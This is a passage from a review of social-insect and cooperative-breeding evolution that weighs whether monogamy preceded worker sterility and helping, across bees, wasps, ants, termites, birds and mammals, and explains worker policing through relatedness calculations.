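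| Vizueta and colleagues | Worker sterility and size difference | Not tested |

The agreement among these studies is weaker evidence than five independent confirmations would be, because several share data. Turner and colleagues took their colony sizes and mating frequencies from Bell-Roberts and colleagues, and they expect their data to resemble Matte and LeBoeuf's because both draw on the same ant genome project. Colony size may also have causes of its own. In *The evolution of cheaper workers facilitated larger societies and accelerated diversification*, Matte, Guénard and colleagues (2025) trace larger ant societies to workers that take fewer resources to produce.

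None of these comparisons repeats the 2008 test of whether workers lost the ability to mate before queens began to mate with many males. Turner writes in her thesis that multiple mating in ants evolved after queens and workers became distinct, but only as background, without testing it. A rerun could apply the transition-rate method to worker mating and high polyandry to determine whether queens ever began to mate with many males while workers could still mate. The candidate trees already exist, but the test needs paternity data from more of the species whose workers can mate.

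## Where multiple mating arose, and where it did not

Queens that always mate with several males are rare. *The Evolution of Multiple Mating in Army Ants* (Kronauer, Johnson and Boomsma, 2007) lists them in honeybees, *Vespula* yellowjackets, leafcutter ants, harvester ants, army ants and the desert ant *Cataglyphis cursor*. Multiple mating arose once each in honeybees, yellowjackets, leafcutters and harvester ants, and almost every descendant species kept it. The paper concludes that it also arose only once in army ants.

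Each origin of multiple mating is therefore a separate check on the order of events. If multiple mating could begin only after workers had lost the ability to mate, each lineage's closest relatives with singly mated queens should already have workers that cannot mate.

### Honeybees and yellowjackets

Honeybee queens mate with between 5 and more than 20 males, depending on the species and the method of counting, according to *Does Patriline Composition Change over a Honey Bee Queen's Lifetime?*. The true number may be higher, because *Cryptic "royal" subfamilies in honey bee (Apis mellifera) colonies* reports that colonies commonly contain daughters of additional fathers that ordinary samples of workers miss. If these daughters are rare, their fathers add little to the colony's genetic diversity. For example, if ten males each father 9.5 per cent of the workers and five more each father 1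 per cent, the queen has mated with 15 males, but her effective mating frequency is only about 11.

The honeybees' closest social relatives are the stingless bees and the bumblebees. Queens in both groups mostly mate once, and stingless bee workers cannot replace the queen. *Mating frequency estimation and its importance for colony abundance analyses* found a single father in 16 of 19 wild colonies of the North American bumblebee *Bombus impatiens*, and an average effective mating frequency of 1.08.

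*Bombus hypnorum* is less regular. *Spatial ecology of a range‐expanding bumble bee pollinator* cites estimates of one to six mates per queen, with 0 to 67 per cent of queens having more than one mate, depending on the population. Bumblebee workers can occasionally still mate, so a population with an effective mating frequency well above two would be a problem for the theory. The published counts don't show whether such a population exists, because a queen with several mates may still use mostly one male's sperm. Otherwise the bees fit the theory, since high polyandry appeared on the honeybees' own branch after workers had lost most of their chance of becoming queens.

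The yellowjackets and hornets are a better test because closely related species with similar habits differ in how often queens mate. Loope, Chien and Juhl (2014), in *Colony size is linked to paternity frequency and paternity skew*, identified the fathers of about 20 females in each of 10 to 12 colonies from five *Vespula* species. Four of these, from the *rufa* group, had small colonies and effective mating frequencies between 1.5 and 2.1. The fifth, *V. flavopilosa*, had about 900 workers per colony and a frequency of 3.1. *Genetic structure and breeding system in a social wasp* reported a relatedness of 0.373 among workers of *V. maculifrons*, which also has large colonies. This corresponds to about four fathers contributing equally. *Dolichovespula*, the other genus of yellowjackets, has small colonies and queens that mate with few males.

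Hughes and colleagues infer that workers had lost the ability to breed as queens before the yellowjackets and hornets diverged. If so, differences in that ability cannot explain why some of these species have more fathers per colony than others. Colony size explains much of the variation, correlating with the number of fathers at about 0.67 across 22 species and subspecies. Loope and colleagues think that large colonies and high levels of multiple mating may have evolved together twice, or once with a later decline in both in the *rufa* group.

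### Leafcutters, army ants and harvester ants

Leafcutter ants belong to a tribe that grows fungus for food. In *Identifying the transition between single and multiple mating of queens*, Villesen, Murakami and colleagues (2002) report that queens of both leafcutter genera, *Atta* and *Acromyrmex*, always mate with several males, while queens of genera near the base of the tribe's family tree, such as *Apterostigma* and *Cyphomyrmex*, mate only once. In *Ant parasite queens revert to mating singly*, Sumner, Hughes and Pedersen (2004) found that queens of the leafcutter *Acromyrmex echinatior* mate with up to a dozen males.

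If Hughes and colleagues are right that workers lost totipotency in the common ancestor of all ants outside the ponerines, the first fungus growers already had workers who could not mate. Their queens still mated only once. Multiple mating appeared later, among ants with far larger colonies and workers of several sizes. *Morphophysiological Differences between the Metapleural Glands of Fungus-Growing and Non–Fungus-Growing Ants* gives colonies of fewer than 100 workers for the basal genera, tens of thousands for *Acromyrmex* and millions for *Atta*. Both explanations of polyandry predict this history, because workers lost the ability to mate first and larger colonies evolved alongside multiple mating.

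Army ants hunt in mass raids and move their nests. Their queens have no wings and mate inside the colony, and new colonies form when old ones split. Kronauer and colleagues estimated about 13 effective mates for *Neivamyrmex nigrescens* and 19 for *Aenictus laeviceps*. In *The Evolution of Extreme Polyandry in Social Insects*, Barth, Moritz and Kraus (2014) found about 6 to 25 per colony in five other species. Multiple mating, mass raiding, wingless queens and colony splitting probably all go back to the common ancestor of army ants, more than 100 million years ago.

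All these traits appear to date from the same stretch of the family tree, so living army ants cannot show which came first. The only known army ant with nearly single mating, *Neivamyrmex carolinensis*, descends from ancestors that mated with many males, so it does not preserve an earlier stage. Its queens went back to one or two mates, and its colonies have up to 19 queens instead.

Kronauer and colleagues report that harvester ants of the genus *Pogonomyrmex* also evolved multiple mating once. These ants and *Cataglyphis* descend from the same non-ponerine ancestor, so their workers had probably lost the ability to mate long before queens began to mate with several males. Turner and colleagues' estimate that some ants have regained worker mating makes this inference less certain for all these ant lineages.

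Moderate polyandry also occurs outside the well-known groups. *Sociogenetic Organization of the Red Honey Ant (Melophorus bagoti)* found an average of 2.82 effective mates per queen in 13 single-queen colonies.

### The difficult case of *Pachycondyla*

An exception is most likely among ponerine ants, because workers in many of their species can still mate, and in some they have replaced the queen. Yet queens of some *Pachycondyla* species mate with several males. *Polygyny and polyandry in small ant societies* (Kellner, Trindl and colleagues, 2007) is a study of mating and family structure in two closely related species from the American tropics, *P. inversa* and *P. villosa*.

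Hughes and colleagues place the loss of totipotency early in this genus's history, before polyandry. That inference is weaker than the one for leafcutters or honeybees. Many of the relatives that could confirm it have workers that mate, so the loss must have happened fairly recently. The result also depends on how the species are related and on how their workers are scored, and Hughes and colleagues often had to assume the scores. A worker with a functional spermatheca in a colony with a highly polyandrous queen would contradict the 2008 finding.

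The genus is also hard to reconcile with the idea that only large colonies gain from multiple mating, because these ants live in small colonies. In the species Kellner and colleagues studied, extra mates may have brought a benefit that does not depend on colony size, or multiple mating may have had few drawbacks for the queens.

### Lineages that kept single mating

Stingless bees are the clearest case of workers losing the ability to breed as queens without queens taking more mates. Since the 2008 comparison, a possible exception to their single mating has appeared in *Heterotrigona itama*. *External morphometric and microscopic analysis of the reproductive system* reports an average effective mating frequency of 2.09 in two commercial apiaries in Thailand, with individual queens ranging from 1 to 3.37. Workers drifting in from neighbouring hives, or a recent change of queen, can make it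 look as if a queen had more mates than she did, so the finding needs confirmation from wild colonies. Even if it holds, it fits the rule that multiple mating arises only after workers lose the ability to breed as queens, since stingless bee workers cannot become queens.

In most ant species, queens mate once or nearly so. Bell-Roberts and colleagues found one mate in 31 per cent of species and an effective number between one and two in another 36 per cent. Yet workers cannot mate in about nine out of ten ant species. Even if every highly polyandrous species were in that group, queens would still have no more than two effective mates in roughly six in ten of its species. The fire ant *Solenopsis invicta*, for example, has sterile workers, but *A Comprehensive Account of the Breeding Systems of the Fire Ant* describes polyandry as uncommon. Some fire ant colonies have several queens, which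 also makes the workforce more varied. Barth and colleagues cite the view that extra queens and extra mates are alternative ways of achieving this variety.

Termites descend from cockroaches and evolved their societies independently of ants, bees and wasps. Both sexes have two sets of chromosomes. *A genomic comparison of two termites with different social complexity* explains that the young of wood-dwelling species can still develop into any caste, while in the higher termites worker and reproductive lines separate early. In *Macrotermes natalensis* they separate in the egg. Even so, higher termites did not evolve multiple mating as honeybees did. *The mating biology of termites* (2011) concludes that polyandry is mostly absent from termites, whose kings and queens form lifelong pairs.

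Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nutritional specialization and social evolution in woodroaches and termites*, looked for traces of that monogamy in DNA. They compared 15 genomes from cockroaches, termites and woodroaches, close relatives of termites that live in small family groups. Many genes that help build sperm tails are missing throughout the termites, whose sperm cannot swim, but the promiscuous woodroach *Cryptocercus* still has them.

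When females mate with several males, the males' sperm compete to fertilise the eggs, so selection preserves the ability to swim. If each female has one partner for life, there is no such competition, and mutations that disable the tail do little harm and can accumulate. In the University of Sydney's *Scientists solve the mystery of why termite kings and queens are monogamous* (2026), Nathan Lo, a senior author of the study, says that the loss of these genes is a strong indicator that monogamy had already evolved, but did not cause it.

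Termites probably lost the genes after they separated from woodroaches, and helping among siblings evolved on the same branch, so the genomes do not show that monogamy came before helping. Cui and colleagues' claim that a reproductive division of labour required monogamous founding therefore depends partly on theory.

Still, the comparison provides the control group that critics said the 2008 study lacked. The termites' close relatives are promiscuous and never evolved sibling helpers, so here the mating system and the helping did change together. But this is a single contrast, and many other things changed on the same branch.

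Cui and colleagues also argue that monogamous founding was not enough for a permanent worker caste to evolve, since wood-dwelling termites found colonies in pairs but their helpers can still breed. They propose that a fixed caste evolved only when the colony remained a family of full siblings for its whole life, probably after termites began to forage over defended territories and colonies stopped merging. This agrees with Boomsma's argument that the pair has to last for life.

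In stingless bees, most ants and the higher termites, the loss of workers' alternatives may have permitted polyandry, but it did not produce it.

### The argument that extra mates became useful

Some biologists doubt that workers' loss of the ability to breed as queens made multiple mating possible. In their account, early queens mated once because a second mate would have brought them no benefit. A colony of twenty workers has few jobs to fill and needs few eggs. Climate, food, nest sites and predators then allowed some species to grow large colonies. More foragers made more trips, each of which could bring disease into the nest. Work became more specialised, so differences among workers became more valuable, and queens needed more sperm to produce a larger workforce. Workers stopped mating in many of the same lineages, but they argue that this had no effect on how many males queens mated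 with.

Edward O. Wilson's reply in Scientific American to the 2008 study and Nowak and colleagues' argument about sperm both belong to this line of thought. But one can accept these benefits without rejecting kin selection. Loope and colleagues treat the loss of relatedness as a disadvantage of extra mates, and they also assume that ecology determines colony size and that mating evolves in response.

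Biologists have proposed many benefits of multiple mating. A genetically mixed workforce may resist parasites better, divide its labour more efficiently, produce more types of worker, and keep the nest in order under a wider range of conditions. Extra mates may also provide more sperm, reduce conflict over the sex ratio, or limit inbreeding in species whose colonies multiply by splitting. They also spread the risk of producing sterile males. If a mate carries one of the queen's own versions of the gene that determines sex, half of her fertilised eggs from him develop into sterile males. Taking several mates doesn't change the average number of these males, but it makes extreme losses rarer. Kronauer and colleagues calculate that, in a population with five versions of the gene, six mates are 1.25 times as good as one if colonies can cope with a few sterile males, but one mate is 4.3 times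 as good as six if even a few are harmful.

Colony size does not predict mating equally well in every lineage.

| Lineage | Mates per queen | Workers per colony |
|---|---|---|
| Basal fungus-growing ants | 1 | fewer than 100 |
| Yellowjackets, *rufa* group | 1.5 to 2.1 (effective) | about 100 to 170 in two species |
| *Vespula flavopilosa* | 3.1 (effective) | about 900 |
| Stingless bees | usually 1 | hundreds to thousands in *Melipona*, many more in some others |
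| Honeybees | 5 to more than 20 | thousands to tens of thousands |
| Leafcutter ants | up to 12 in one *Acromyrmex* | tens of thousands to millions |
| Army ants | about 6 to 25 (effective) | about 100,000 to 15 million |
| Higher termites | usually 1 | up to millions |

The wasps and the fungus growers fit the idea that colony growth made polyandry useful, but stingless bees fit it badly. Some have enormous colonies, and *Melipona* colonies multiply by splitting, as honeybee colonies do, so neither size nor splitting is enough to produce polyandry. Termites are weaker evidence against the idea, because a king lives with the queen and supplies sperm continuously. A second father would normally mean a second resident king, which is probably harder to evolve than a few extra matings on one flight. Within the army ants, Barth and colleagues found no relationship between colony size and the number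 of mates across nine species. But even the smaller colonies in their study are very large compared with those of other ants, so any benefit of size may already have levelled off.

The idea that queens mate with several males to get enough sperm has more specific problems. Loope and colleagues cite a study of the baldfaced hornet in which a male carried over two million sperm, about 100 times what a queen stores. They also point out that a queen short of sperm should use all she receives, and since males vary in how much they supply, some would father far more workers than others. But in wasps with larger colonies, fathers have more equal shares. Kronauer and colleagues regard the sperm explanation as unlikely in general, since selection could favour males who deliver more. Queens of two well-studied army ants do need several males to fill their sperm stores, but Kronauer and colleagues think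 this is probably a result of long-established polyandry.

### Parasites that went back to one mate

Social parasites allow a more direct test, because they use another species' workers and have little or no need for a varied workforce of their own. If queens take extra mates because a varied workforce is valuable, a parasite with polyandrous ancestors should return to single mating.

Sumner and colleagues compared *Acromyrmex echinatior* with its parasite *A. insinuator*, its closest relative, which recently evolved from it. The host's queens mate with up to a dozen males, and the parasite's queens mate with one. The two species are otherwise so similar that parasitism is the most plausible reason for the change. The researchers conclude in their abstract that the "costs of polyandry" are probably specific to a free-living lifestyle. The result is easier to understand if the benefits are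 specific to that lifestyle, because a parasite that had escaped only the costs would have no reason to stop mating with several males.

Loope, Lopez-Osorio and Dvořák (2017), in *Convergent reversion to single mating in a wasp social parasite*, found the same return to single mating in *Dolichovespula arctica*, a wasp that produces no workers and whose ancestors sometimes mated several times. Parasites that still raise many workers of their own have kept multiple mating. *Vespula squamosa* takes over the nest of another yellowjacket species but then produces many workers. Their relatedness is 0.357, equivalent to between four and five males fathering equal numbers of workers.

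Not every workerless parasite has reverted to single mating. Loope, Lopez-Osorio and Dvořák discuss two that have not. In the ant *Plagiolepis xene*, more than half of the queens mate with two to four males, and *No reversion to single mating in a socially parasitic ant* suggests that multiple mating has almost no disadvantages for them. This is plausible, but it weakens the test unless someone measures those disadvantages independently. Otherwise reversion counts as evidence that multiple mating is favored for the benefits of a varied workforce, but a failure to revert does not count against this because it can be attributed to the lack of disadvantages.

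The reversions also do not identify which benefit mattered, because a queen who produces no workers needs both fewer sperm and less variety. They do show that polyandry can disappear even when extra mates carry no risk of workers resisting or leaving. *A. insinuator* queens depend on another species' workers, whose relatedness to the parasite's offspring does not change with how many males the queen mates with, yet these queens still take only one male.

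### Separating tolerance from usefulness

Both explanations can be true. Workers' inability to leave could remove an obstacle to polyandry, and larger colonies could then provide a reason for it. The disagreement is over whether the obstacle ever existed, and most of the lineages above cannot settle that. In the wasps and the fungus-growing ants, workers had probably lost the ability to mate before colony sizes diverged, so these groups provide evidence only about whether polyandry is useful in larger colonies.

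Species with large colonies whose workers can still mate would be the most informative. Their queens should mate once, despite the benefits of a varied workforce, if polyandry could evolve only once workers would tolerate it, and with several males if it only had to become useful. Small colonies whose workers cannot mate are common among ants, and regular high polyandry there would count against the view that only large colonies benefit. The *rufa* yellowjackets are suggestive, because *Vespula vidua* queens average 2.1 effective mates in colonies of only about 172 workers. If their ancestors had larger colonies, however, the extra mates could be left over from that time.

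Dating these changes could also help explain why high polyandry arose. If it tended to appear soon after workers lost the ability to mate, while colonies were still small, the loss would seem to have removed an obstacle. If it appeared tens of millions of years later, once colonies had grown, that would suggest it arose because it had become useful, though workers' ability to breed as queens might still have prevented it earlier.

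An experiment would have to start with a species whose daughters can still leave, such as a social sweat bee, and compare families with one father and with several in nests of equal size. Researchers would need to measure how many siblings a helper adds and how many offspring she could have raised alone, then calculate whether helping still passes on more of her genes when there are two or more fathers. Counting the daughters that stay would not be enough, because daughters may be unable to detect a second father. If so, they would stay at first even if leaving would pass on more of their genes, and the response would take generations to evolve.

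They would also need to measure whether the mixed families grew faster or survived disease better. If mixed families did better but their daughters gained more by breeding than by helping, then polyandry was already useful and the daughters' option to breed held it back. If mixed families did no better and their daughters still gained more by helping, then that option was not an obstacle, and queens mated once because extra mates were not yet worth having.

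## Societies whose helpers can still breed

In many animal societies, helpers never lose the ability to breed. A young bird that feeds its parents' next brood may leave a year later, find a mate and start its own nest. If honeybee and leafcutter workers tolerate a family with several fathers because they cannot leave, helpers who can leave should be less tolerant. Helping should therefore begin mainly where females mate with one male, and tend to disappear where they start to mate with several.

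Birds offer the best test, because helping has evolved and been lost many times among them and biologists have checked the paternity of chicks in hundreds of species. *Sex versus sociality* (2010), a commentary by the biologist Jerry Coyne in Why Evolution Is True, reports that about three-quarters of pair-breeding species show some promiscuity.

### Where helping began in birds

Cornwallis, West and colleagues (2010), in *Promiscuity and the evolutionary transition to complex societies*, compared 267 bird species and classed 35 as cooperative breeders. A species qualified if, in some part of its range, at least 10 per cent of nests had helpers that rarely or never breed. These helpers are usually grown offspring of the breeding pair. Species such as the dunnock, in which the extra adult at the nest may also breed, did not qualify because the monogamy hypothesis concerns only help within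 families.

They measured promiscuity as the percentage of broods with at least one chick fathered by a male from outside the group, so a helper who fathers a chick in the nest where he helps does not raise the figure. This measure is cruder than effective mating frequency because a brood with one outside chick counts as much as a brood full of them.

A statistical model put promiscuity at 5 per cent of broods in cooperative species and 15 per cent in the others. According to Coyne, the raw averages are about 12 and 24 per cent. Among 30 cooperative species, those with more promiscuous females had helpers at a smaller share of their nests.

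Cornwallis and colleagues then used the family tree to reconstruct the birds' ancestors. In their reconstruction, cooperative breeding arose 33 times. Ancestors whose descendants became cooperative had chicks with an outside father in an estimated 1 per cent of broods, compared with 19 per cent for ancestors whose descendants did not. Lineages with low promiscuity became cooperative at more than twice the rate of lineages with high promiscuity.

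These percentages imply small changes in relatedness. Suppose that half the chicks in an affected brood have outside fathers, and a different one each time. Raising the share of affected broods from 5 to 15 per cent then lowers average relatedness between siblings from 0.49 to 0.46. The benefit-to-cost ratio that helping must exceed rises from about 1.03 to 1.08, so a helper in the more promiscuous species has to raise about 5 per cent more siblings. That could determine whether a bird helps when helping and leaving are almost equally good, but a difference in food or vacant territories could easily outweigh it. Promiscuity may therefore be associated with other traits that discourage helping. The effect is much larger in the most promiscuous species, where outside chicks in 80 per cent of broods raise the ratio to about 1.5.

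Low promiscuity is also not enough to produce helpers. Puffins and other seabirds are strictly or almost strictly monogamous, but none is known to breed cooperatively.

### When females became promiscuous

Origins of helping also test the monogamy hypothesis, but losses test more directly whether helpers abandon a family of mixed paternity when they can. Cornwallis and colleagues estimated that birds lost cooperative breeding 20 times. Cooperative ancestors whose descendants gave up helping had chicks fathered by outside males in 8 per cent of broods, compared with 2 per cent for those whose descendants kept it. This fits the prediction, but the difference was not significant (P = 0.07). P here is the share of the model's samples in which the order was reversed, so the odds under the model are about 13 to 1 in favour of the prediction. The paper's statement that high promiscuity can lead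 to the loss of helping is somewhat stronger than that result.

If the result holds, birds differ from ants, bees and wasps with fixed castes, among which no lineage is known to have given up colony life after queens began mating with many males. It would also partly answer Nonacs's complaint that Hamilton's rule seems to explain only increases in cooperation, because in birds a fall in relatedness would have reduced cooperation.

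In *Group formation and the evolutionary pathway to complex sociality in birds*, Downing, Griffin and Cornwallis (2020) repeated the analysis with an evolutionary tree of 4,730 bird species and paternity data for 352. They separated 140 cooperative species that live in families from 32 in which unrelated adults come together to breed. They also counted any brood with several fathers as promiscuous, whether or not the fathers belonged to the group.

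| Ancestors | Study | Estimated share of broods affected | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not cooperative, and descendants stayed so | Cornwallis and colleagues | 19% | 7–34% |
| Not cooperative, but descendants became so | Cornwallis and colleagues | 1% | 0.1–8% |
| Cooperative, and descendants stayed so | Cornwallis and colleagues | 2% | 0.5–16% |
| Cooperative, but descendants gave it up | Cornwallis and colleagues | 8% | 1–24% |
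| Independent breeders that stayed so | Downing and colleagues | 20% | 7–50% |
| Independent breeders that formed family groups | Downing and colleagues | 17% | 4–50% |
| Independent breeders that formed non-family groups | Downing and colleagues | 41% | 14–93% |

Downing and colleagues emphasise that non-family groups had the most promiscuous ancestors, and that mixing family and non-family groups had blurred earlier comparisons. But the monogamy hypothesis applies to family groups, and their ancestors were hardly less promiscuous than those of independent breeders. The estimates were 1 and 19 per cent in the 2010 study, and are 17 and 20 per cent in the newer one. The two studies use different sets of species, evolutionary trees and definitions of promiscuity, and the newer intervals are wide enough to include a real difference. But the later estimates give much weaker support to the idea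 that helping began where females were unusually faithful.

The number of losses is even less certain. Downing and colleagues estimated that birds lost family-based helping 33 times by their main method, 7 times by another and 219 times by a third, though they consider the last figure unlikely. The 2010 analysis had assigned every ancestor to one category or the other with near-certainty. If estimates vary that much with the method, the 2010 count of 20 losses is much less secure than it looked, and so are the estimates of how promiscuous those ancestors were.

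### Mammals

Dieter Lukas and Tim Clutton-Brock found in *Cooperative breeding and monogamy in mammalian societies* (2012) that cooperative breeding in mammals evolved only in socially monogamous species, which make up about 5 per cent of all mammals. Social monogamy means that one breeding female and one breeding male share a territory. The female can still have young by other males, but in these species she seldom does.

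The mammal result avoids the main weakness of the 2008 insect comparison, whose critics objected that solitary ancestors may nearly all have mated once anyway. Monogamy is rare in mammals. Cooperative breeders occur among rodents, carnivores and primates, which probably represents at least three separate origins. If 5 per cent of ancestral lineages were monogamous and mating made no difference, all three would have fallen among them about once in 8,000 times. (The share of monogamous lineages in the past may have been higher, which would make the coincidence less remarkable.)

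Monogamy was not enough for helpers to evolve in mammals either. Lukas and Clutton-Brock (2012), in *Life histories and the evolution of cooperative breeding in mammals*, point out that many monogamous lineages never produced helpers. The lineages that did produce them also bear several young at a time, which gives a helper more to do. Lukas and Clutton-Brock (2017), in *Climate and the distribution of cooperative breeding in mammals*, report that fewer than 1 per cent of mammals breed cooperatively, so at most about one monogamous species in five has helpers. They also report that cooperative breeders tend to live where little rain falls.

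### Insects whose helpers can leave

Sweat bees, hover wasps and paper wasps should be the closest comparison with honeybees and ants, because they belong to the same order and their helpers can still mate. In the 2008 comparison, no species whose workers could still breed as queens had high levels of multiple mating, which supports Boomsma's description of it as a "fringe phenomenon" in these groups.

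An occasional second mate hardly changes the average genetic benefit of helping, so it is not a counterexample. Suppose one queen in ten mates with two males who father equal shares, and daughters cannot tell how many times their mother mated. Averaged over all families, a helper would have to raise about 2.6 per cent more siblings than she could have had offspring for helping to match breeding. At one queen in four, the figure is below 7 per cent. A real counterexample would be a species in which most queens have several effective mates and most daughters stay although they could breed elsewhere. The nearest candidates are the *Pachycondyla* ants and perhaps the bumblebee *Bombus hypnorum*, but it is doubtful how much opportunity their workers have to breed as queens.

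There are few polyandrous species to compare, so it is hard to see whether helping declines when queens take more mates. There is better evidence on whether helping depends on what the helper would gain otherwise. Bourke (2014), in *Hamilton's rule and the causes of social evolution*, collected 12 field studies that measured relatedness, benefits and costs in wild populations, five of them on paper wasps and their relatives. In ten of the 12, the animals gave up some reproduction of their own. Selection favoured helping overall in five of these ten, and in three more it did so only in some years or group sizes. Helping made no difference in one and was not favoured in the last, a sweat bee whose queens may manipulate their workers.

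In some species, whether a female does better by helping or by nesting alone varies from year to year. Females of the carpenter bee *Xylocopa sulcatipes* can guard a shared nest or nest alone. Guarding was the better choice in 1986 but not in 1987, when rivals took over few nests and a solitary female probably did better. In the paper wasp *Polistes annularis*, joining another female's nest gave no advantage in a drought year, when shared nests were less productive. It did the following year, but only in groups of two or three. Because these shifts happened without a change in relatedness, the benefits of helping and leaving seem to be nearly equal in these species, and a lasting fall in relatedness should often be enough to make leaving the better choice.

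Nonacs, who doubts that helpers gain at all, and Bourke both cite Raghavendra Gadagkar's work on the wasp *Ropalidia marginata*. Bourke treats it as a case in which helpers benefit from joining a nest, and Nonacs as one in which they do not. The result evidently depends on how researchers estimate what a helper would have achieved alone, which they can observe only in the females that left.

### Unrelated helpers and heirs

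Many birds help broods that are not closely related to them. A review by Riehl, which Downing and colleagues used for their classification, sorted 213 cooperative species by kinship. In 118, only relatives help a breeding pair. In the other 95, or 45 per cent, groups regularly include unrelated helpers or breeders.

Some of these species fit the theory. In 31 of them, unrelated adults breed together, and few give up breeding. Downing and colleagues found that where such groups contain several females, the females share the breeding in 95 per cent of groups, compared with 6 per cent in family groups. Females in non-family groups also lay fewer eggs as the group gets larger, whereas females in family groups lay more. In the groove-billed ani, a kind of cuckoo, females that breed together destroy over 30 per cent of the eggs.

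The remaining 64 species are harder to reconcile with the idea that helpers tolerate mixed families only when they have lost their alternatives. Most of their groups form as families, and unrelated birds join later. Reconstruction suggests that family groups also evolved before groups with unrelated helpers. The sequence resembles the one in honeybees, but the birds never lost the ability to breed elsewhere, so something else must keep the mixed group together.

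One possible reason for helpers to stay when the queen has several mates is that they may inherit the nest, as in Nonacs's model. In the earlier invented example, a worker adds six siblings by staying or raises five offspring by leaving. If she stays, she might also inherit the nest and raise six offspring there. Staying is then the better choice if her chance of inheriting is at least about 8 per cent when the queen has two mates, or 28 per cent when she has ten. Birds seem to fit this reasoning, since subordinates feed the young more in species where they are more likely to inherit the territory.

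The chance to inherit a nest is not always enough to make helping worthwhile. In Bourke's survey, females of one carpenter bee species and at least two paper wasp species gained some offspring by taking over the nest or laying eggs in it, but fewer than they could have had alone. Natural selection could therefore favor helping only if it also benefited their relatives. In other paper wasp populations, females who join a nest have more offspring of their own than they would alone.

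Long life could have a similar effect, because it gives a helper more time to wait for a vacancy. In *Sex, long life and the evolutionary transition to cooperative breeding in birds* (2015), Downing, Cornwallis and Griffin propose that helping can evolve despite high promiscuity if the birds live long enough.

Helpers can also choose whom to help. Birds do not seem to recognise half-siblings within a brood, but they can use calls, or the replacement of a parent, to judge whether a whole brood is related to them. Cornwallis and colleagues expected helpers to discriminate most at intermediate levels of promiscuity, where some broods consist of full siblings and others don't. They found this pattern, but their data covered only 15 species and the credible interval just includes zero.

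Fairy-wrens are the most striking exception. According to *Evolutionary origins and persistence of infidelity in Malurus* (2013), the female lives with several adult males who all feed her young, yet she typically mates with males from other groups. One explanation is that helpers make her less dependent on her partner's care, which frees her to mate with other males. Promiscuity would then result from helping, and would persist because the helpers still gain enough by staying.

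### Correlation and cause

Cooperative species are less promiscuous than others. If helping often leads to infidelity, as it may have in fairy-wrens, that would weaken this association between monogamy and helping, so it could not have produced it. A greater problem is that helping may lead to fidelity. Once daughters and sons help at the nest, a female may gain by staying faithful, since her helpers are then full siblings of the new brood. Low promiscuity could then have evolved after helping.

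Reconstructing the ancestors is meant to show whether faithfulness or cooperation came first, but if a lineage became faithful after it became cooperative, the method would assign some of that faithfulness to the ancestor. Coyne also worried that some traits change too often to reconstruct. *Evolution of female promiscuity in Passerides songbirds*, a study of 202 species, supports this concern, since it found that promiscuity varies widely even among close relatives. Coyne also suggested that promiscuity might affect how often lineages split into new species, which would change the number of promiscuous species without any effect on helping.

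Other traits could influence both mating and helping. Promiscuous songbirds migrate more and have shorter pair bonds, and a young migrant has less chance to stay on its parents' territory. Measures of promiscuity also leave out changes of partner. Rubenstein, Botero and Lacey (2016) point out in *Discrete but variable structure of animal societies* that these measures also omit the number of breeding females in a group.

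Mating may also affect an earlier step than helping. *Family living sets the stage for cooperative breeding and ecological resilience* estimates that birds rarely went straight from non-family life to cooperative breeding. The rate was 0.002, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 for the steps into and out of family life and between family life and helping. Low promiscuity might therefore affect whether the young stay at home or whether those at home help, and comparing cooperative with non-cooperative species does not separate the two effects.

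In mammals, there is some evidence that helping did not cause monogamy. According to a University of Cambridge account of later work by Lukas and Clutton-Brock, monogamy evolved where females lived too far apart for one male to defend several. But where females are widely spaced, young animals may also have little chance of breeding alone, which would encourage helping whatever the mating system.

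Bourke concludes that establishing causes requires experiments, and some researchers have already altered relatedness, benefits or costs in insects and microbes. He also noted in 2014 that nobody had shown, in bees and wasps whose helpers can still breed, that helping becomes more common where Hamilton's rule is satisfied and less common where it is not.

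## What holds a genetically mixed colony together

Unlike a young bird, a honeybee worker cannot leave to start her own family when helping is no longer worthwhile, but this does not guarantee that she will cooperate. As a larva, she would gain by developing into a queen, and as an adult, by replacing some of the queen's sons with her own. Although honeybee colonies contain the daughters of many fathers, neither conflict does them much harm. Some of the mechanisms that prevent this harm are older than multiple mating, and others result from it.

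### Adults decide which larvae become queens

Adult workers bring the food that usually determines a female larva's caste, so they can make her a worker by feeding her less. The University of Sussex's *Conflict resolution* describes this as coercion, though it adds that workers still pass on some of their genes by raising brothers and sisters.

Bourke explains why a larva might resist becoming a worker. Suppose the colony raises a fixed number of new queens, so that a larva who becomes a worker leaves her place to a sister and has nieces and nephews instead of offspring. Her relatedness to offspring would be 0.5, while her relatedness to nieces and nephews is 0.375 if her mother mated once and only 0.15 if her mother mated with ten males. Mating with ten males instead of one therefore almost triples what the larva gains by becoming a queen, from 0.125 to 0.35 per offspring.

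The adults don't share this interest. A worker cannot tell full sisters from half-sisters, so all female larvae are worth the same to her, and she does best if the colony raises only as many queens as it can use. Bourke thinks this conflict has existed since the first worker castes but seldom becomes open, because the queen or the adult workers can usually settle it. Where larvae can determine their own caste, too many become queens and the workforce shrinks. In the stingless bee *Schwarziana quadripunctata*, some larvae in worker cells develop into dwarf queens, and workers kill them.

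Control over larvae almost certainly came before multiple mating. Bumblebees, stingless bees and the European hornet all have distinct castes, and their queens mostly mate once. Multiple mating made this control more important, because larvae then had more to gain by escaping it.

### Whose sons a worker should raise

Feeding does not prevent adult workers from laying male eggs. Other workers can stop them from having sons by policing, which means eating the eggs or attacking the layers. In his lecture slides *Male Production*, Ratnieks explains when policing is worthwhile, using an argument he published in 1988.

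However many males the queen mated with, a worker's relatedness is 0.5 to her own sons and 0.25 to the queen's. Her relatedness to another worker's son does depend on the number of mates, because it is half her relatedness to his mother. For a queen with k equal mates, this gives

r_nephew = ½ × (1/4 + 1/(2k)) = 1/8 + 1/(4k)

Destroying another worker's egg is worthwhile for a worker if a brother takes the nephew's place and she is more closely related to the brother. This holds when 1/4 > 1/8 + 1/(4k), or k > 2.

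| Mates of the queen (k) | Own son | Queen's son | Another worker's son | Gain from replacing a nephew with a brother |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 | +0.10 |
| Very many | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | +0.125 |

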